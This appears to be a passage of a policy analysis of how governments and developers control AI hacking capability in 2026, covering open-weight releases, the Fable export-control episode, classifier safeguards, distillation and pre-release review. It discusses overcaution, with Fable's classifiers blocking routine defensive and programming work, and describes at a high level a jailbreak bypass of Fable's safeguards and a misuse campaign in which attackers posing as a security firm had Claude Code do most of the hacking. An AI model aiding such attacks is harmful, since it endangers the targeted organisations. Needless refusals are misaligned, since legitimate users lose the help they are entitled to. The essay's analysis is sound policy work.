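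Better evidence now exists, at least for hacking. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes joint tests that the British and American government institutes ran between those dates. On AISI's 32-step simulated attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at hacking, averaged step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. The later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge, so K3's six-step lead over GLM-5.2 probably understates its progress.

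These figures are far better evidence on the fourth question in the procedure than anything available in 2024, but the baseline is still debatable. K3 was a moderate advance over GLM-5.2 but added nothing new compared with the best closed models. The second comparison is misleading if it relies on a hosted model being as available to a criminal as a downloadable one, because the hosted model has filters and an owner who can cut off the account.

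The baseline for marginal risk also rises with each more capable release. Suppose ten developers publish models in turn, each raising the best public model's success rate on hacking tasks by five percentage points. Each developer can truthfully say that its own release adds little, but together they add fifty points. Marginal risk is a good test of whether blocking one release would help, but a government that used no other test would never find reason to object to any of these. A government also needs a fixed level of ability at which it will reconsider, however small the last step was.

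The political argument in 2026 has mostly been about a cruder measure, restricting Chinese open-weight models, which some US officials suggested and American companies campaigned against. A letter published by Microsoft (2026) in August argued that America's lead in AI would depend on a strong open ecosystem rather than on any single frontier model. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea but objects that the campaign went too far, because open-weight developers should still have a duty to reduce foreseeable risks. This seems right. The benefits of openness justify caution about blocking a release, but the tests that would show whether to block it are still needed.

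### What a government can still control after publication

Export controls can still help after publication, as Khawam argues, but the weights are no longer a useful point of control. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* points out that a rule against foreign downloads would force publishers to check who their users are and would do little about domestic misuse. A single permitted user could also get around the rule by passing the file on.

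The computers needed to run the model are a better candidate for control. Few people own enough chips to run Kimi K3, so most users will rely on a company that does. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for abandoning export controls that don't work, but it also argues that companies providing access to a model are often in the best position to deal with misuse. They can watch for attacks and close accounts, much as the developer of a hosted model can.

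Control over hosting gives some protection against individuals, but only for a while. A lone hacker without access to a hosting company might have to wait only 6 to 12 months before a similarly capable model can run on one gaming chip. A criminal group can rent bare machines and install the model itself, and a state has its own data centres. Hosting controls therefore work best against the people with the fewest resources, unlike chip controls, which work best against states that want to train models.

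The best time to act is before publication, but the US government has direct authority only over American developers, and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. If it had banned all American developers from publishing weights in autumn 2026, American companies and researchers would have lost a domestic supplier, with almost no delay for attackers seeking the most capable open-weight model. The Chinese government could cause a much longer delay, and its draft export rules suggest that it may want to.

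American policy may have some indirect influence on Chinese models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. This might explain why Moonshot's K3 was good at most things but weak at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so the copied answers would have contained few examples of hacking. If so, a safeguard on a hosted American model also limited an open-weight Chinese one, but only briefly. Within about three months, Moonshot's next model was far better at hacking.

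### Whether weights are speech

A US law against publishing weights would also have to survive the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. *The Open-Weight Paradox* treats the question as nearly settled because courts have recognised code as speech. But the cases it relies on concerned source code that people could read, and courts have usually given weaker protection to what code does than to what it expresses.

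Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights mainly work as instructions to a machine. Programmers use source code to exchange ideas, whereas nobody reads a list of a trillion numbers to learn what its author thinks. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues instead that weights deserve the strongest protection available, because language models are made from human expression and model it. The government would then have to prove that a restriction served a compelling purpose and was as narrow as possible.

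Rozenshtein's argument is more persuasive for a bare file of weights, but the Supreme Court might not agree. Even Mark and Scher, who doubt that weights are speech, classify a limit on open release as an administrative prior restraint, in which an official decides in advance whether someone may publish. American courts are especially suspicious of such restraints. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, concludes that because the question is open, any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections from the start.

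In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court set out procedural protections for film-makers facing censorship. A censorship board must decide within a short fixed period. To stop a showing, the board rather than the film-maker must go to court and prove its case, and the court must rule promptly. A licensing system for model weights could copy these rules, but it would also need a definition of danger precise enough for a judge to apply, such as a score on a named test.

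Speed would matter even more for models than for films. If open-weight models trail closed ones by three to seven months, a model would be obsolete by the time its developer won a year-long appeal. A slow procedure would therefore amount to a ban even if every judge sided with the developer. But a short deadline would require the government to have testers and evidence ready before the application arrives, which it did not have in June 2026.

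A ban on downloading foreign weights might also violate the First Amendment, which protects readers as well as speakers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans send in a written request before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Whether an American company has a similar right to receive a Chinese model again depends on whether weights are speech.

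### Removing dangerous material before release

A developer can also publish a model after trying to make it less dangerous, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. During training, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in the later stage of training, where the model learns by trial and reward. Moonshot removed both, kept the ordinary programming tasks, and compared the result with a version trained with both left in.

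The comparison used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux operating system. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to produce a working attack. The version with all the data succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the released version on 81%. Their predecessor, K3, succeeded on 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

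The removal undid about a sixth of the improvement from training. The full training had raised the success rate by 57.2 percentage points over K3, and the removal lowered it by 9.5 points, doubling the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. The published model still succeeded more than twice as often as the one Moonshot had published in July.

An attacker might also make up the difference by trying more often. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, success on 81% of tasks within three attempts would mean a success rate of about 43% per attempt. Five attempts would then solve 94% of tasks, more than the uncut version managed in three. Some tasks are probably beyond the released model however often it tries, which would make the real gain smaller. Still, extra attempts take few resources, and nobody can limit them on a private machine.

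The removal probably achieved so little because hacking is close to ordinary programming. A model that can understand a large program, spot a mistake in it and test a repair already has most of the skills it needs to exploit the mistake. Moonshot evidently wanted to keep those skills, and the released model scored 65.7% on a general test of coding agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Moonshot also started the removal late, since it built K3.1 Pro on the same base as K3 and changed only the later training.

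Removal may work better where dangerous knowledge is more specialised. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of a small model's training data before training began. The model still lacked this knowledge after they tried to retrain it on 300 million tokens of such material, and its general abilities did not suffer. It could still use dangerous information included in a prompt, but the user had to supply that information. This is an advantage over refusal training, which leaves the knowledge in the model for anyone who removes the refusals.

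Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). The company said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This is consistent with AISI's later tests, in which K3.1 Pro performed about as well as a closed model from June. But the promise is modest, because it allows open-weight models to become as dangerous as closed ones after a short wait, without the filters that closed models have. Moonshot argues that the wait lets capability spread gradually and that open models help organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review. Both benefits depend on defenders using those months to improve their security.

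Moonshot reported that DeepSeek's rival open-weight model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test. An attacker who found the trimmed Kimi inadequate could download V4.1-Flash instead, so Moonshot's removal of the data caused almost no delay by itself. It would have caused more if DeepSeek had done the same. Maier suggests that other developers could publish the same comparison with and without the removed data, and a government could reasonably require this of any developer within its reach. Such a requirement would interfere far less than a licence and would show how much danger each developer had chosen to leave in its model.

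## Limiting who may use a hosted model

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can decide who uses the model and what they may do with it. It can admit only customers it has checked, or admit everyone and block dangerous requests. It can also change these restrictions later, which is impossible once the weights are public. Anthropic used both approaches for its strongest models in 2026. The US government then required a licence for every foreign user, and the public lost access to one of those models for 18 days.

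### Giving a model to defenders first

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it gave the model only to a select group of companies, so that they could repair their software before hackers had a comparable tool (Albergotti, 2026, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). The programme, called Project Glasswing, had found over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in important software by the middle of June, according to Cody.

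A flaw stays dangerous until someone writes a repair and users install it, so this number shows that Mythos is good at finding flaws but not how much safer anyone became. If each repair took an engineer two days, 10,000 repairs would keep about 90 engineers busy for a year. On Commey's analysis, the head start helps little unless defenders finish most of that work before attackers find a substitute for Mythos.

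Within roughly two months of the Mythos announcement, ordinary customers could use a partial substitute. The April version, Mythos Preview, was the first of two models to complete the 32-step attack on AISI's simulated corporate network. The second, GPT-5.5, succeeded less often, in one attempt out of ten, but OpenAI was selling it to the public by 12 June at the latest.

Ten attempts are too few to show how far apart the two models were. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. A less reliable model may also be nearly as useful to a patient attacker. If the true rate were 10%, an attacker who made 22 attempts would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, though on a real network the failures might alert the defenders.

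Open-weight models took longer to catch up. In June, Anthropic released a stronger version, Mythos 5, and again restricted it to selected organisations. These defenders had about five months before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. Anyone with enough chips could run Moonshot's model without supervision.

Adding an organisation to the list protects more software but also makes a leak more likely, because outsiders could gain access through it. Albergotti reports, from one unnamed source, that the White House suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. This is weak evidence, because it was unclear which group it was or how it got in, and Anthropic said officials had not raised the matter during their talks in June. But such a leak would be unsurprising. If each of 100 organisations had a 1% chance of letting an outsider in during a year, independently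 of the others, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did.

### Two products from one model

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. This let Anthropic keep the model's hacking abilities for people it had vetted while selling its other abilities widely.

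Fable's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that examine requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic set them to block some requests that were probably harmless. Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers should then reach only harmless material. Anthropic made this safety margin much wider for Fable than for any earlier model. It also kept customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse.

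A jailbreak is a way round such safeguards. Anthropic calls a jailbreak narrow if it unlocks one specific behaviour and universal if it unlocks a whole class of them. The company said at launch that it probably couldn't prevent every jailbreak, so it aimed to ensure that any jailbreak would either be narrow or require a lot of resources to produce. By the end of June nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable.

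### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic says that the government approved Fable's release. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cites people briefed on the matter who said the Commerce Department's own testing had found no significant concerns. But on 11 June, two days after the release, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so the warning was harder to dismiss as an attack by a competitor. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

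At about one o'clock on Friday afternoon, officials telephoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw both models. Anthropic asked what the danger was and left them running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

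Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter had not ordered it to cut off. Fable was unavailable by about ten o'clock that night.

The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that, in return, Anthropic committed to work with the government on standards and future releases. In April Anthropic had chosen who could use Mythos, but now the government had to approve the list. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to the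 public the next day.

### How serious the bypass was

Officials objected to both the danger of the bypass and Anthropic's handling of it. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that they believed the bypass gave Fable's users the full hacking abilities of Mythos. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the risk minor and refused to fix the bypass. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an unnamed official says the company knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway.

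Anthropic disputes nearly all of this. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call had contained no details of the problem, only a demand to remove the model, and that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything. Its main defence was a set of tests in which it gave the code from Amazon's report to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws that Fable had. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to show how to exploit one of the flaws. All eight other models that Anthropic lists could produce the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

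Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, but outsiders broadly supported it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. More than 80 security specialists signed an open letter asking for the models back. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also concluded that the abilities Amazon described were not cutting-edge.

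Anthropic and the government were partly assessing different things. Anthropic measured the abilities the bypass had actually exposed, which other models already had. An official told Axios that Fable worried the government because the model behind the safeguards was stronger than anything else on the market. If a small gap in the safeguards might have led to a large one, the officials had a reason to worry, and Anthropic's tests don't fully rule it out. Anthropic says the technique never reached any ability unique to Mythos and that government testers agreed the safeguards were extremely strong, but that agreement came after the order.

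In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the lawyer Loveless sets out the case for acting before the facts were clear, which is that a quick suspension prevents an irreversible transfer and experts can settle the technical argument later. This is a reasonable defence of a short pause but a much weaker defence of a rule about nationality, because an American criminal could have used the same bypass as a foreign one.

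The order does badly on the four tests of overreaction. On marginal risk, the public evidence suggests that the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. The order also restricted the wrong people. Anthropic already blocked users in hostile countries, so the order mainly excluded allies and foreigners living in the United States. Lutnick gave no details that would have let an outside expert check the threat. He also published no standard that Anthropic could meet to get its models back, although it got them back through negotiation in under three weeks.

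Other critics thought the government was inconsistent. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, argued that if officials considered such limits lawful and necessary, they should have applied them to similar models from other laboratories. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, pointed out in a LinkedIn post quoted by CyberScoop that the bureau that stopped Fable was also letting companies sell powerful AI chips to China in return for a share of the price.

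R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* connects the order to an earlier dispute. In February, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the government use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection, and Amazon's warning is enough to explain why officials acted that week. But the dispute may help explain why neither side trusted the other enough to agree on a pause by phone.

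### The price of the fix

Anthropic got Fable back into use partly by training a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report over 99% of the time. Anthropic admits that the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, but has not said how many more. Security professionals had already complained that Fable refused routine defensive work, and CyberScoop expects the change to make such work harder.

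The new classifier could easily block many harmless requests for each attack it stops, because real attacks are rare. Suppose that Fable receives 10 million programming requests a day, that 100 of them use the reported technique, and that the classifier wrongly blocks an extra 0.5% of the rest. It would then stop 99 of the 100 attempts each day and block about 50,000 more harmless requests, or roughly 500 for every attack stopped.

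When the system blocks a request to Fable, it passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so the user still gets some help. This makes the block less annoying, but it also raises doubts about what the block achieves, because Opus 4.8 found the same flaws as Fable in Anthropic's tests. If Opus 4.8 answers the request, an attacker loses very little, while an honest programmer who needed Fable's extra ability has to manage without it.

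### Checking who the customer is

The June order tried to make models safer by restricting who could use them according to nationality, which hosted services rarely know. An internet address roughly shows where a computer is, but not its owner's nationality. Under the export regulations, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful resident. Lutnick's letter covered both sending the models abroad and releasing them to foreigners in the United States. If using a model counts as an export, Anthropic would have needed a licence for an American on holiday in Paris as well as for a French visitor in Boston, so it would have had to check both location and legal status.

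Many users also never log in to Anthropic's service. They use another company's program, which sends their requests to the model through an API, a connection between pieces of software. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that companies might need to control these connections too, including any internal tool or autonomous agent that passes a foreign employee's work to the model. A bank with staff in twenty countries would have to track which of its programs used Fable and who used each one.

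Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, and at that scale even an accurate check would shut out many legitimate users. A check that wrongly failed 1% of 200 million users would lock out two million people, and a spy with a good forged document would still get in.

Checks make more sense for customers who rent large amounts of computing power, because there are fewer of them and each contract is worth more. A provider can afford to investigate a company that wants to rent 2,300 chips, but not a student who pays $20 a month. In June 2026 a coalition asked Congress, in a letter publicised by the advocacy group FDD Action (2026), to make American cloud providers verify who their customers are, much as banks must.

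Glasswing suggests a sensible compromise for hosted models. Anthropic checks the organisations that want its model's full hacking ability and lets everyone else use a restricted version. This limits the burden of checks to a few customers who can show a professional need. It keeps out individuals and most criminal groups, but not a state that has infiltrated one of those customers. However, small organisations with no security staff also need protection, and they are the least likely to be approved.

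### Whether an answer is an export

The June order rested on an unusual reading of the law. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends a question to its model and receives a reply. Both powers that Lutnick cited depend on the answer.

One of Lutnick's sources was section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company it needs a licence because there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military-intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. The department often sends similar notices privately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says it has used them for chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. Lutnick's other source was section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of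 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before.

Neither power fits the order well. The rule on military intelligence covers only a short list of countries, yet the order also restricts Canadians. Mayer Brown accepts that officials had some factual basis for fearing that foreign spies would use the models, but it found no precedent for a worldwide licence on those grounds. House members asked in a letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026).

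More basically, the law controls transfers, and it is not obvious that Anthropic had transferred anything. The problem is clearest for a user inside the United States, where the deemed export rule applies only if the company releases "technology" or source code to a foreign person. For the rule to apply, Fable has to count as technology and its replies as releases of that technology.

The law defines technology as information that someone needs to develop, produce or use another item. Missile blueprints are technology because people need them to build the missile. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick never named any item that someone needs Fable or Mythos to develop, produce or use.

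The argument about release is even harder for the government. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology itself. A Fable user never sees the weights, the design or the source code. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes a 2014 opinion in which BIS decided that a company does not export a program by letting people use it online, provided they don't download it. Fable's case seems very similar, although the paper cautions that BIS opinions apply only to the facts of each case.

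The Harvard essay accepts that Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights probably do receive technology. The order therefore had a stronger legal basis for restricting those few people than for restricting the public. Yet the government loosened the restrictions on staff first. On 26 June it exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the controls on Mythos but left the controls on Fable in place.

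The government's best reply is probably that a rival could use distillation, which means training its own model on Fable's answers. If that works, each answer transfers a little of what makes Fable valuable, and enough answers might amount to a release. The essay objects that the regulations already deal with a similar case. Programmers write source code, and a computer turns it into object code, which it can run but people can barely read. A patient engineer can work backwards from object code to source code, but the deemed export rule still excludes object code.

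This comparison is useful but not conclusive, because the regulations expressly exclude object code but don't mention a model's answers. A court might also treat a company that had copied Fable differently from one that was only able to. But that would support an order against the company doing the copying, and almost none of the people who lost Fable in June were trying to build a rival.

Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who doubts that publishing weights is protected speech, has also suggested that a particular answer might count as technology if it contained information that someone needed to make a controlled item. The user receives the answer, so it would clearly have been released. The essay replies that Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not particular answers, most of which did not exist yet. Rozenshtein's theory would in any case fit a duty to block certain answers much better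 than a ban on certain users.

The government might instead have used the Treasury's sanctions powers, which already reach some cloud services for Russia. But the statute behind those powers protects the exchange of "informational materials", and according to the essay this route is even weaker. Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly method, in which BIS could publish a temporary classification listing the technical abilities that make a model subject to control. Other developers would then know in advance whether their models qualified.

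### A dropped lawsuit and an unfinished bill

The courts nearly had a chance to decide the question. Legion LegalTech, an American company whose developers in Canada used Fable, sued the government in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* describes the company's central argument, that no existing export classification covers the use of a model hosted in the cloud.

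A week later the government lifted the controls, and Legion dropped the case. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of its lawyers, who said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge has ruled on that question, and the Commerce Department has not given up its reading of the law and could send another letter like the first. A company that received one would have to obey at once or risk prosecution, and an order that again lasted only a few weeks might end before a court could rule.

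Congress could settle the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which the House approved in January 2026. Legislators mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips, but the differences between the bill's two versions matter a great deal for hosted models. BIS would have to write detailed rules after either version passed.

| | House version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
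| Users it covers | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Items it covers | Anything subject to US export law | Items on the Commerce Department's control list |
| Services it covers | Any access over a network | Rented computing infrastructure only |
| Could it cover a chatbot? | Probably | Probably not |

The House version would apply only if the commerce secretary decided that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, which gives the secretary very wide discretion. IAPS, a research group on AI policy, warns in its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that a broad bill could give the executive sweeping authority over ordinary software. But it finds the Senate version too narrow and recommends covering managed services, because a Chinese company that couldn't rent bare machines could still train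 a model on a service that runs the machines for it. IAPS adds that a law that covered hosted models could at least set limits on what BIS may do, so that officials would not have to stretch powers written for something else.

Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that BIS lacked the power it used in June, since Congress would have little need to grant a power BIS already had. Senator Dave McCormick, one of the bill's sponsors, made the same point about rented chips. The inference is sensible but not decisive, because legislators sometimes write a law just to remove doubt. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 and stalled in the Senate, and the new one was still in a Senate committee when IAPS wrote about it after the June order. The November 2026 rule on remote access avoided the problem for chips by requiring a licence to supply the data centre, but that method won't work for hosted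 models because providers don't ship them to users.

### A customer with a false identity

Rules about who may use a model do little to stop users who lie successfully. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used Claude Code, its hosted programming tool, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers had posed as a security firm testing its clients' defences. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state was behind the attack, and estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in at only four to six decision points in each cycle of the operation.

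A licence requirement for foreigners would probably have made no difference. Anthropic already prohibited the use of its products from within China, and a group willing to lie about its employer would also have been willing to lie about its nationality. Cody argues that no export rule could prevent such a case, because a defender's request looks the same as an attacker's.

That is often true of a single request, but a provider can see many requests from the same customer. A customer who probes 30 unrelated organisations is either a security firm or an attacker, and the provider could ask for proof that the organisations had agreed to the test. Checking the target's consent may be more useful than checking the customer's passport, since it catches domestic criminals too. But it would slow honest security firms, which sometimes need to start work within hours of an attack.

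The case also shows an advantage of hosting. Because the attackers were using Anthropic's computers, the company had records from which it could estimate how much of the work Claude had done. If the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no company would have had those records, and the 30 targets might never have learned that AI was involved.

### Copying a model through its answers

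Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, gets around access limits more slowly than a false identity does. It may have larger effects, though, because it permanently gives a rival developer some of the original model's abilities. Its importance depends on how much the new model actually learns from those answers, and experiments have produced quite different results.

In an early study from 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to copy ChatGPT by training small open models on its answers. People who compared them often rated the copies as highly as the original. But more careful tests showed that the copies had mostly picked up ChatGPT's confident style, and had gained little ability on tasks that those answers did not cover.

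Reasoning seems to transfer much better. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its reasoning model R1, to train a smaller model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The smaller model then scored 72.6% on a difficult American mathematics competition, against 79.8% for R1 itself. When DeepSeek instead trained the same small model by trial and error, it scored only 47%.

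This result probably overstates what a rival could take from a hosted model. DeepSeek owned R1 and could use its complete written reasoning, whereas a company can show customers only the final answer. The smaller model also had considerable ability before DeepSeek began, as did the models in the studies where 1,000 examples were enough. A set that small can teach a capable model to use knowledge it already has, but it can't contain all of the stronger model's knowledge.

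Distillation also copies only what the provider allows its model to output. If Michael Kratsios was right that Moonshot had distilled Fable, this may be why the company's Kimi K3 was weak at hacking. Copying a skill takes many good examples, so a filter that an individual might get past once or twice could still protect a dangerous skill from being copied.

Limits on how much each customer may use a model give weaker protection. Collecting 800,000 answers in three months takes about 8,900 requests a day, which would stand out if they all came from one account. A thousand accounts would each need to make only about nine requests a day, which is normal use. A provider would have to notice that the accounts were working together. Better identity checks would help by making each false account more expensive to create.

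A provider may also have little time to notice copying. When Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, Fable had been available to the public for less than three weeks in total, about three days before the June shutdown and two weeks after it. Kratsios's accusation remains unproven, and Moonshot could have learned from other models. But if it did copy Fable, it did so in that time, and a control introduced a month after Fable's release would have been too late.

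## Government review before a model is released

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the US government restricted Anthropic's models, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which began to set up a way for officials to examine developers' strongest models before release. Officials can then ask for changes to a dangerous model while it is still in the laboratory, which is less abrupt than demanding them after release from a company with hundreds of millions of users. The review is voluntary, at least on paper, and few people outside the government and the largest AI companies have read its rules.

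### What the order provides

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), begins by requiring several agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process" that measures how well AI models can hack. The agencies must also set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

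This test is closer to the danger than President Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations, because it measures what a model can do. But developers can't learn their score on a secret test until they have a model to submit, whereas they can calculate training compute before training starts. The test also covers only hacking, so it would miss a model that was mediocre at hacking but very helpful to someone making a pathogen.

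The order then describes a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, aiming to protect critical infrastructure.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order doesn't say the public will get a model after the 30 days, although many press reports said it would. The 30 days come before the partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on how long they may have it to themselves. If a developer handed over a model on 1 March, and the partners got it 30 days later and had it to themselves for two months, the public would wait until the end of May.

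An earlier draft of the order gave the government 90 days. Trump planned to sign it in May but postponed the signing after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, had talked of vetting models "just like an FDA drug" (Just Security, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, 2026). The signed order cut the period to 30 days and added a sentence saying that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models.

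That sentence means only that section 3 creates no licensing power. It does not stop an agency from using a power it already has, and section 5 expressly preserves such powers. The Commerce Department could therefore demand a licence for Anthropic's models ten days later without breaking the order. Under section 5, the order also gives nobody rights they can enforce in court, so a developer couldn't rely on it to sue if officials took 40 days instead of 30.

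### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Officials began restricting releases before they had written the framework. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

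OpenAI's own figures support that description. The company's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says that the strongest version was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, it found flaws but did not turn them into a complete attack by itself. Anthropic had never sold Mythos Preview to the public, so officials had a better case on marginal risk than they had against Fable.

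OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June, but objected to making such a process the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users who needed them, including people who defend networks. Over the next two weeks CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 8 July Axios reported that the government had given a "green light", and the public got GPT-5.6 the next day, 13 days after the partners.

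The White House denied that it had approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in a statement (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). That may be legally correct, but *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had received a green light. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had approved the model. Two weeks earlier he had used export controls to force a competitor's models off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as an instruction.

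It is hard to judge what the 13 days achieved because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, didn't describe the "many changes" he said the company made during the talks. If any of them closed a serious gap in the safeguards, the benefit would have lasted much longer than the delay, but if they were all trivial, the public gained very little from the wait.

Altman said he would support reviews that were "understandable, fair and quick". This one was reasonably quick, but its fairness is more doubtful. Anthropic's Fable returned to the public on 1 July, so for eight days customers could use Anthropic's best public model but not OpenAI's. Officials had published no standard that would explain the difference. Companies replace their best models every few months, so the timing of a review can be worth a lot of money to a competitor.

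### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by their deadline of 1 August and went through it with staff from selected companies three days later, but decided not to publish it. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House in September to release the text. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) complained in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered or whether companies could still share models with foreign governments.

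Some details of the framework have leaked. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that a covered model is one that is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but that the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) quotes a source who summarised the government's definition as "you know what I mean". That may work for the few companies that talk to officials every week, but a new developer would have no way of knowing whether the definition applied to its model.

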